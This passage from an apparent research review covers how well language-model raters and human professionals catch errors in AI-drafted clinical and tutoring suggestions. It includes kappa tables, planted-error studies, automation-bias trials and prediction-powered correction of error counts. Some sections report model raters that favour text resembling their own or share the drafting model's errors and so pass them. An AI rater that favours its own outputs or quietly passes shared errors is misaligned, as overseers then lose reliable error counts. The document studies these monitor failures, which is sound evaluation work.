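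The accuracy of a model's ratings depends heavily on how much of this evidence it is given. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six models as raters of an AI agent that looks up results and places orders in a simulated hospital record. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold dose or a misreported lab value. With only the task and the agent's final answer, the raters flagged 56% of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. With the agent's actions and the data from the record as well, they flagged 7% of the correct runs and most of the faulty ones. Adding the agent's written reasoning didn't help overall, and it made the raters 18 percentage points worse at spotting misreported values. This suggests that a model rating a drafted reply to a patient should be given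 the patient's record but not the drafting model's explanation.

#### One claim at a time

A rater who gives one verdict on a long text can overlook a single false sentence. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that avoids this by splitting an answer into separate claims. For each claim, the system retrieves relevant passages, and a model uses them to mark the claim true or false. The system then rewrites the false claims, which a rater would not do. A person can check each verdict quickly because it comes with one claim and the evidence for it.

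False flags add up across the claims in a suggestion, though. If a model wrongly flags 2% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of error-free suggestions with ten claims each.

Even experts can disagree about single claims. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, experts checked 631 facts from summaries of cancer research and agreed with each other at kappas of 0.36 to 0.43. A panel of five models agreed best with the experts, at a kappa of 0.67, when it accepted only facts that at least four models supported. The researchers chose this rule using the same facts, so the 0.67 is probably slightly too high.

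Splitting a suggestion into claims doesn't reveal omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models score pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error. The models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking more votes barely helped.

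Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. One version of this caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so both missed most of the notes with omissions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts themselves, and a panel of models checked whether summaries included them. The panel's agreement with the majority vote of seven physicians had a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. Working out what a text should contain may therefore be harder than checking whether it does.

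#### The human check

Finally, people rate a sample of the items the model rated. In Ellis, Hazel and colleagues' (2026) *When Patients Cut In*, a study of AI phone calls to patients, two annotators checked 60 simulated calls for each of two model raters. The kappas between the model raters and the annotators' final labels were 0.942 and 0.933.

A rater can have a good kappa even when its errors all go one way. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a model labelled whether 300 generated texts gave a patient a particular diagnosis. It agreed with a human annotator on 85.0% of them (kappa 0.72). But 19 of its 51 positive labels were wrong, and it missed no real positives. After looking at the direction of the disagreements, the researchers reviewed every positive label that rested on symptoms alone, and reversed 890 of the 1,084 such labels on model-generated text.

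### The Penda comparison

Korom and colleagues compared the models' ratings with those of physicians who had rated the same visits. In this comparison, both the models and the physicians rated the clinicians' work, not AI Consult's suggestions.

| Category | Measure | Two physicians | GPT-4.1 and a physician | o3 and a physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Within one point | 77.8% | 87.0% | 86.6% |
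| | Kappa for an error | 0.260 | 0.283 | 0.306 |
| Investigations | Within one point | 66.0% | 65.1% | 70.5% |
| | Kappa for an error | 0.285 | 0.268 | 0.294 |
| Diagnosis | Within one point | 69.1% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| | Kappa for an error | 0.232 | 0.277 | 0.307 |
| Treatment | Within one point | 67.1% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| | Kappa for an error | 0.223 | 0.346 | 0.338 |

The paper says that the models agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with each other. This is true of o3 in every category, though only barely for investigations, and of GPT-4.1 in every category except investigations. The gap is clearest for treatment. o3 would predict how another member of this panel would rate a Penda visit at least as well as a second physician would.

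This doesn't establish that the models were right more often. Suppose each visit has a typical verdict, and each physician gives it 75% of the time and the opposite verdict 25% of the time. Two physicians will agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of visits, while a model that always gives the typical verdict will agree with each physician on 75%. These percentages would be the same even if the typical verdict were wrong, perhaps because most of the panel trained under guidelines that don't suit Nairobi. To find out who was right, Penda would need a reference standard for some of the visits, such as a decision by local specialists who knew what had happened to the patient.

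The models' ratings also showed larger benefits from AI Consult in most categories. The table gives the relative reduction in errors among clinicians who had the tool.

| Category | Physician raters | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

One possible reason for the larger difference is that the models' ratings were less noisy, since random rater error makes a difference between groups look smaller. Another is that AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Clinicians with the tool had spent weeks learning to write notes that passed its checks, and two other OpenAI models then graded those notes. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the effect.

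The kappas offer a rough check on whether GPT-4.1's ratings showed larger effects than the physicians' only because they were less noisy. If so, its effects should exceed the physicians' by about the ratio of the two kappas. For treatment, the ratio is 1.55 and GPT-4.1's effect was 1.7 times the physicians', which is close. For history-taking, the ratio is only 1.09 but the effect was 1.5 times as large. A longer, fuller note should also matter most for history-taking, so the models may have given better ratings to the style of note that AI Consult encouraged. The calculation ignores differences in the raters' overall error rates, so the gap is only a reason to suspect this. Ratings by another company's model would be a useful test.

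### How many errors model raters catch

The useful figures for an audit are sensitivity and specificity, given here for Ghafouri's six raters with access to the full run, including the agent's reasoning.

| Rater | Planted errors flagged (sensitivity) | Correct runs passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 97% |
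| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 97% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 99% |

Even with these figures, only a quarter of the best rater's flags would be correct if 1% of runs contained an error. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained for medicine, did worse than the general model and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses.

The sensitivities also average over eight kinds of error, most of which are wrong actions. The kind closest to a factual error in a draft is a misreported value, and the raters caught only 49% of those on average. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations raters gave for passing a run, and nine noted the contradiction with the record. The raters had to decide whether the run was correct and safe, and apparently some treated a wrong number as harmless. Asking them separately whether any statement is false might catch more of these errors.

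Fox and colleagues found similar results for clinical texts that physicians had labelled. At 90% specificity, their model rater caught 51.3% of the 156 texts that contained an error. It had no source document, so it could rely only on general medical knowledge. Adding an instruction to check for completeness, with the prompt otherwise unchanged, raised sensitivity from 87.8% to 96.8% but lowered specificity from 47.2% to 27.1%. The instruction made the model more likely to flag any text, but no better at distinguishing texts with errors from those without.

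Overall agreement with experts can be a poor basis for choosing a rater. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six models with clinical experts who had marked errors in German letters to cancer patients. Depending on the model and prompt, the raters caught between 13% and 90% of the errors. The rater that caught 90% had the lowest agreement with the experts (AC1 of 0.517), presumably because it also flagged a lot of acceptable text. A hospital choosing by AC1 would have ranked it last, although it could be the best choice for a first screen if a person rechecks every flag.

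Rechecking a model's flags can be a lot of work. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a model flagged all six answers that most of the clinicians considered unsafe, but its specificity was 0.55 and about four in five of its flags were false. Because there were only six unsafe answers, the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 61%.

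*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three model raters were 7 to 11 percentage points less accurate on non-English health conversations than on English ones. None of these figures comes from maths tutoring, so a tutoring team would have to test its rater on errors planted in real chats.

### When the rater resembles the drafting model

If a drafting model has learned a wrong dose from its training data, a rater built on the same model has probably learned it too, and will pass the draft. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors, of which 60 are slips and 40 are learned errors that the rater shares. If the rater catches 80% of the slips and 10% of the shared errors, it finds 52. Errors planted to test a rater usually resemble slips, so the test would show a sensitivity of 80%, and a team using that figure to correct the count would estimate 52 / 0.8 = 65 errors instead of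 100. Giving the rater evidence that contradicts the shared errors would help, as would testing it on the drafting model's real errors.

A rater might also favour text like its own. Pakull and colleagues had models choose between discharge summaries written by people and by models, and showed each pair in both orders. When the order changed a rater's choice, the odds that the change favoured the model-written summary were between 2.6 and 13.8 to one. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o ranked answers that included its own, and its ratings differed significantly from the physicians'. The researchers hypothesise that it recognised its own writing. Ghafouri found no favouritism towards agents from the rater's own model family after allowing for the type of error.

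Shared mistakes seem to be the bigger problem, and using several models only partly solves it. Ghafouri scored raters by the share of faulty runs they flagged minus the share of correct runs they flagged. The best single rater scored 0.81 and all six together scored about 0.85, a small gain that Ghafouri attributes to overlapping errors. For misreported values, majority voting did worse than the average rater alone, flagging only 35% of them.

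### Correcting the model's count with expert labels

A model rater doesn't have to be very accurate if the team can measure how far off its count is. The model labels every suggestion, experts label a small random sample, and the team subtracts the average difference between the two. This is *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. With a label of 1 for an error and 0 for no error, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the formula for a proportion as

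estimated error rate = model's flag rate − average of (model's label − experts' label) in the sample

Suppose a model flags 4% of 10,000 suggestions, and experts then label a random 500 of them.

| | Experts find an error | Experts find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Model passes | 3 | 475 | 478 |
| Total | 12 | 488 | 500 |

The model's label is too high by 1 for each of the 13 false flags and too low by 1 for each of the 3 missed errors, so the labels are too high by an average of (13 − 3) / 500, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's 4% gives an estimated error rate of 2%, or about 200 suggestions instead of the 400 the model flagged.

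This correction doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the experts' labels come from the same suggestions as the model's. But the experts have to read a random sample of suggestions, not just the flagged ones.

The estimate has two sources of chance error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *v*/*m*)

Here *p* is the model's flag rate, *n* the number of suggestions it labelled, *v* the variance of the differences and *m* the number of expert labels. In the example, *v* is 16/500 − 0.02² = 0.0316. The standard error is 0.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 500 expert labels, which gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.6%.

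The experts' labels alone give an error rate of 12/500, or 2.4%, with an interval of 1.1% to 3.7% by the same kind of approximation. This interval is narrower, so adding 10,000 model labels made the estimate less precise. The model disagreed with the experts on 16 suggestions, more than the 12 errors the experts found. When errors are rare, the basic method improves precision only if such disagreements are even rarer than the errors.

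A later version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they are noisy:

estimated error rate = experts' rate in the sample + *w* × (model's flag rate overall − its flag rate in the sample)

Setting *w* to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's labels. The best weight in the example is about 0.38, which gives an estimate of 2.4% + 0.38 × (4.0% − 4.4%), or 2.2%, with an interval of 1.1% to 3.4%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the gain as an effective sample size, the number of expert labels that would give an equally narrow interval without the model. Here it is about 690, so the model's labels narrow the interval as much as 190 more expert labels would. If the model had made only two false flags and missed one error in the sample, even the basic method would have an effective sample size of about 1,600.

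The intervals rely on an approximation that is less accurate for small samples, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* suggests resampling the data instead. The team must also fix the sample size in advance, because the interval is invalid if they keep adding labels until the result looks good. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) applied the method to three sets of exam questions with 5% of the answers labelled, and the intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time. Coverage could be poorer for live suggestions, where errors are rarer than wrong answers in hard exams.

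The formula also treats the experts as correct, so if the model flags a real error that they missed, that flag counts as a false positive.

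## How often professionals catch wrong suggestions

Professionals who receive drafts during a chat or a clinic check them while a pupil or patient waits, whereas experts who audit logged drafts have written instructions and as much time as the team will pay for. In the experiments described below, professionals caught between about a fifth and about three quarters of the wrong suggestions they saw. None of these experiments took place during real tutoring or patient care.

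### Planting errors

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need to know which suggestions are wrong before anyone responds to them, so they plant the errors themselves:

1. They collect suggestions like the ones the tool produces and check that they are correct.
2. They introduce a known error into some of them.
3. Professionals work through the mixture without knowing which suggestions are faulty.
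4. The researchers compare what each person sent or decided with the list of planted errors.

Suppose 20 clinicians each handle 20 drafts, four of them faulty. The results here are invented.

| | Clinician changed the facts | Clinician left the facts alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Correct drafts | 16 | 304 | 320 |

If all 36 changes to faulty drafts fixed the error, the catch rate is 36/80, or 45%. The rate of needless corrections, which excludes edits such as changing a greeting, is 16/320, or 5%. The first rate is the clinicians' sensitivity, and the second is one minus their specificity. A study should report both, because a clinician who rewrote every statement in every draft would have a perfect catch rate.

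Researchers can't calculate the catch rate from an ordinary log, because it doesn't show which unchanged drafts were wrong. In this example, a researcher who read the 52 drafts with changed facts would find the 36 corrections but not the 44 missed errors. Researchers who plant errors know the total in advance, but a planted error that a clinician missed in live work could reach a patient, so these studies normally use invented patients.

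### What logs of draft use show

Logs record how often professionals worked from a draft, and that share is an upper limit on how often a wrong draft could have affected the reply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks. The clinicians started from GPT-4's draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%) and from a blank page in the rest.

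In 302 of the 529, the clinician then kept very little of the draft, with a match of less than 10% on the researchers' main measure. Clinicians kept more in the other 227 replies, a quarter of the total, which typically shared 86% of their words with the draft. Even the 302 typically shared 58% on this second measure, so a wrong phrase could have survived in some of them too.

These figures describe clinicians' exposure to drafts, not how carefully they checked them. Clinicians who started from a blank page may have spotted an error, disliked the tone or not read the draft, and those who kept nearly every word may have checked every statement or none. The paper takes its results as a sign of safe use, but the researchers measured word overlap and time, not errors in the messages patients received.

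Exposure also varies a lot within a hospital. The Dutch neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and the gastroenterologists in 30%. In a 2023 pilot at Stanford, the average clinician used 20% of the available drafts (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*). Clinicians with more replies to write tended to use a smaller share, so only about 14% of all available drafts were used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that changes to the prompts raised use from 12% to 20% at the New York health system. That rise could reflect better drafts or less careful reading.

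### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The planted-error experiment closest to these inbox tools is the simulation with 20 primary care physicians whose test drafts included both inaccuracies and omissions. Biro and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The physicians came from 13 sites of a health system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each read 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the 18 drafts contained a serious error, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

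- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

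Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft without correcting the error.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had sent at least one draft with an error.

The sample is small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share who would miss it runs from 41% to 85%. All the physicians also saw the same four errors, and another four might have been easier or harder to spot. The simulation had no comparison group writing replies without drafts, so it can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. Some of these physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

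### Trials with a comparison group

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got unaltered recommendations. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations for the other group.

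Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice; the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

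These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of wrong advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. This drop can't be converted into a catch rate, because a correct diagnosis could come from a physician who rejected the wrong advice or from one who never looked at it. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

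A second randomised study came closer to live work. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A commercial assistant listened and generated possible diagnoses during each conversation. For each consultation, the researchers randomly chose whether to show the doctor these suggestions. The cases were hard enough that the assistant made many errors on its own, so the researchers didn't plant any.

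| | Suggestions displayed | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in which the assistant was wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |

When the doctors could see a wrong suggestion, they made the same mistake 57% of the time (first column). When they couldn't see it, they made that mistake 40% of the time, presumably because the symptoms that led to the wrong suggestion also misled them. Seeing the suggestion therefore seems responsible for only a minority of the matches. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to 37, so it could be due to chance.

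Overall, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three choices in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. In an exploratory analysis, however, the assistant lowered accuracy by about 8 points on the easiest quarter of cases, where doctors were nearly always right on their own and bad suggestions had more room to lower accuracy. The researchers defined easy cases by how well doctors did without the assistant, so some of that drop may be regression to the mean.

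### Noticing an error without acting on it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system that grades teaching videos. Unlike in live tutoring, nobody was waiting for an answer, but the study measured both catches and false alarms. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and graded each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's grades and reasons, rated their agreement with each one from 1 to 5, and could revise their own grades.

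The researchers replaced some of the AI's grades with ones at least two points away from the original. They analysed 26 of these planted errors alongside 80 grades that were about right. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its grades, but did not mention planted errors. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a catch.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct grades. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of those two points off to 41% at three points and 55% at four. Real errors might be harder to catch, because the researchers kept only planted errors that the experts could verify from the video.

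A false-alarm rate of 10% is manageable when a quarter of the grades are wrong, as in this experiment. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong, false alarms would outnumber catches by more than 20 to one.

The experts seldom changed their own grades, revising 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI grade. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But the experts had already graded each video independently, so keeping their own grade was usually the right response to a planted error. In a message tool, by contrast, the text on the screen is the model's, so a clinician who suspects an error has to act on that suspicion to avoid sending it.

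### What changes the catch rate

#### Time pressure and workload

The evidence on time pressure comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own assessment and then saw an AI's. They were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was correct. Time pressure did not make them give in to wrong advice more often, but it made the consequences worse, and their performance fell further than time pressure alone would explain. The researchers suggest that the frequency may have stayed the same partly because of how they simulated time pressure. The result may not carry over to drafted messages, because someone who starts by reading a draft has no first assessment to defend.

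Cusacovich and colleagues measured workload by counting the simulated consultations each doctor had completed in the previous two hours. The assistant seemed to help less when doctors had completed more, but the interval included no difference. The study measured the effect on diagnostic accuracy, not on catching wrong suggestions. Biro and colleagues list burnout and workload as possible reasons for the missed errors but tested neither. Evidence from live work is only indirect. For example, tutors in the LearnLM study reported that the tool was useful for supporting several pupils at once, which divides a tutor's attention, but nobody measured how many errors got through as a result.

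#### Expertise

Experienced professionals resist wrong advice better than less experienced ones, though not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a laboratory experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

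| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that judged its staff by their accuracy on a typical day, when the suggestions are correct, would not notice that the less experienced staff depended on the AI.

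General experience also helps little when a professional doesn't know the relevant fact. One video in Dong and colleagues' study placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

#### How rare the errors are

People who monitor reliable machines may stop looking for faults. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their simulation because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but every physician saw 18 drafts, four of them faulty, so we can't tell from the results whether a different share of faulty drafts would have changed the catch rate.

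Even that 22% is far above most error rates reported for live tools. About a quarter of the mammogram suggestions were wrong, and so were half of the recommendations to one group in the Pakistani trial. If professionals become less vigilant as errors become rarer, these experiments overestimate the catch rate in everyday use. But people may also read less carefully when no real patient is involved, which would lower the catch rate in experiments.

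Experiments with realistic error rates would be expensive, mostly because busy professionals would have to read so many drafts without errors. At an error rate of 1%, a physician would have to handle about 400 drafts, instead of 18, to see four faulty ones, and 20 physicians would have to handle 8,000 between them.

#### How convincing the draft is

Many people who work with language models think polished text makes errors harder to catch. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argues that obvious inventions are easy to spot and that convincing false answers cause the trouble. Sarah Preum, who co-led a study of drafted replies, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one".

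*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the plausible concern that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this. An experiment could test it by planting the same error in a polished draft and a clumsy one, then randomly assigning which version each professional sees. The closest laboratory evidence, discussed under remedies below, concerns citations that seem to support a wrong answer.

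#### False statements and omissions

Omissions are easy to overlook. In the simulation with 20 physicians, only five noticed that the warning about ketoacidosis was missing. The simulation doesn't show whether professionals miss omissions more often than false statements, though. Two of its errors were mainly false statements and two were mainly failures to mention an emergency, and at least 65% of the physicians missed each of the four.

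There is clearer evidence on how well AI catches errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. No human reviewers took part, so the result only suggests which errors might be hard for people to catch.

For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts during live use. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Physicians can therefore notice omissions while using a tool, but the counts include only what they noticed. Omissions may have been easier to catch than expected, or there may just have been a lot of them. One hallucination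 would have been easy to miss because it changed only one word, describing a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate".

### Remedies and their cost in time

#### Showing the sources

If a draft comes with citations, the professional can check it against them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026) tested this in the laboratory with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA, along with its sources. The physician judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer.

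Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 64.6%. The average conceals a large split:

| Physician's view of CORA's sources | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | Switched to CORA's answer when CORA was right and the physician had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No source supported CORA's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
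| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |

Citations helped physicians accept good advice, but when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, most of them gave up a right one. This was not a randomised comparison of answers with and without citations, so physicians may have judged the sources more favourably on questions where they were already unsure and would have changed their answers anyway. Still, the figures suggest that the presence of a citation is no substitute for checking whether the source supports the statement about the particular patient, which takes time.

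#### Explaining the reasoning

A tool can also show its reasoning so that the professional can check it for mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Three groups saw GPT-4's advice on 20 cases. The first saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The fourth group had no AI advice.

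Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without advice. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, they still gave it about 30% of the time. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gave the model's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think radiologists stop looking for other diagnoses because the list seems complete.

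The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise wrong advice. It may well help compared with a list, but radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation also followed wrong advice only 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning did not lead to noticeably more catches than that format. Some of the reasoning's advantage may have come from the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave the short answer. When the researchers kept only cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

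The step-by-step advice was also three times as long, at about 189 words instead of 63. A radiologist with an unusual scan may have time to read that much, but a tutor deciding whether to send a one-sentence hint probably doesn't.

#### Labels, warnings and training

A simpler idea is to remind people that the suggestion came from a machine. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who sorted excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some saw "Suggested tags", others saw "Suggested tags from AI", and a control group saw no suggestions. The AI label added less than a second per excerpt, but people found the suggestions about equally helpful with and without it. Across the experiment, workers largely adopted the suggested tags. They weren't professionals, and the task was partly a matter of opinion, so the study gives no catch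 rate.

The suggestions saved no time. Workers who saw them took about 78 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds in the control group, partly because they also had to answer a question about whether the suggestions had been helpful.

All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course may have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did, because both groups had taken it. Similarly, Dong and colleagues told every expert to verify the AI's grades, so their study can show that the instruction didn't solve the problem, but not whether it helped.

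#### How much time there is to spend

Professionals have to check suggestions in the time a tool saves them, and tools used in live work have often saved little or none. Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in the time clinicians at Stanford spent on replies, although they reported a lower mental load. Researchers at Dartmouth warn that editing a draft may take a physician longer than writing the reply from scratch.

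In the Dutch hospital's logs, clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they started the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. They then spent less time writing, 74 seconds instead of 88. The whole task took a median of 153 seconds with the draft and 157 seconds from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. An extra minute checking each draft would raise the total to about 213 seconds, over a third longer than writing from scratch.

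## What uncaught errors do to results

A wrong suggestion that gets past the professional doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. The pupil may spot the mistake, or the patient may already know the right dose. The expected number of harms therefore depends on four quantities:

expected harms = suggestions × error rate × share not caught × share that cause harm

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 suggestions and 1% of them, or 100, contain a factual error. If professionals miss 60% of those errors, 60 take effect. If 10% of those 60 each harm one person, the tool harms six people.

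Halving any of the four quantities halves the expected harm if the other three stay the same, but they may not. If a new model made half as many errors, but professionals became less watchful and missed 90% of them instead of 60%, the expected harm would fall from 6 to 4.5, not to 3.

The formula also counts every harm equally, whether it is a day of stomach ache or a stroke. In the next example (also invented), the tool makes two severe errors as well as the 100 minor ones, and the last two columns measure harm in days of ill health.

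| Kind of error | Wrong suggestions | Missed | Expected harms | Days lost per harm | Expected days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 | 60 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Severe | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

The severe errors are 2% of all errors but account for 94% of the expected harm. A second tool that made 300 minor errors and no severe ones would have three times the error rate but cause about a sixth of the expected harm. A clinic's own experience is a poor guide to this risk, because about nine in ten clinics that used the first tool for 10,000 suggestions would never see a severe harm.

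### The chain in Penda's clinics

Agweyu and colleagues' audit of the first version of AI Consult includes a figure for every step. It starts from potentially harmful advice instead of factual errors, but the calculation is the same.

| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that physicians reviewed | 1,469 | |
| Responses with potentially harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
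| Clinician adopted the advice fully (25) or partly (42) | 67 | 58% |
| Follow-up found that the advice had harmed the patient | 0 | 0% |

The last row is reassuring, but 67 is a small number. By the rule of three, up to 4.5% of the adopted advice could have caused harm, or three patients in the 1,469 visits. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations over those three months. If the rest resembled the sample, up to 75 patients could have been harmed even though the sample showed no harm. This estimate assumes the follow-up would have found every harm.

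The 58% also needs careful interpretation. When the clinicians' own notes contained a risk, the tool led them to remove or reduce it only about 22% of the time, so Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. But many of the responses with major safety concerns failed to challenge a mistake already in the notes. A clinician can "adopt" such advice by changing nothing, but has to revise the plan to adopt good advice. Inertia may therefore explain some of the gap, and some of the 67 patients would have received the same care without the tool.

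### Experiments with wrong feedback

Researchers can test the effects of wrong advice on people solving maths problems, which would be unethical with patients. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 252 learners worked through twelve problems on a tutoring platform. A language model wrote the feedback. One group got accurate feedback, a second got feedback with errors half the time, a third got feedback that always contained an error, and a fourth got none.

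Learners given accurate feedback and learners given feedback that was always wrong both improved significantly between the pre-test and the post-test, and both improved more than learners given no feedback. Those whose feedback was always wrong were also more confused than the group without feedback and spent longer on the task. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain.

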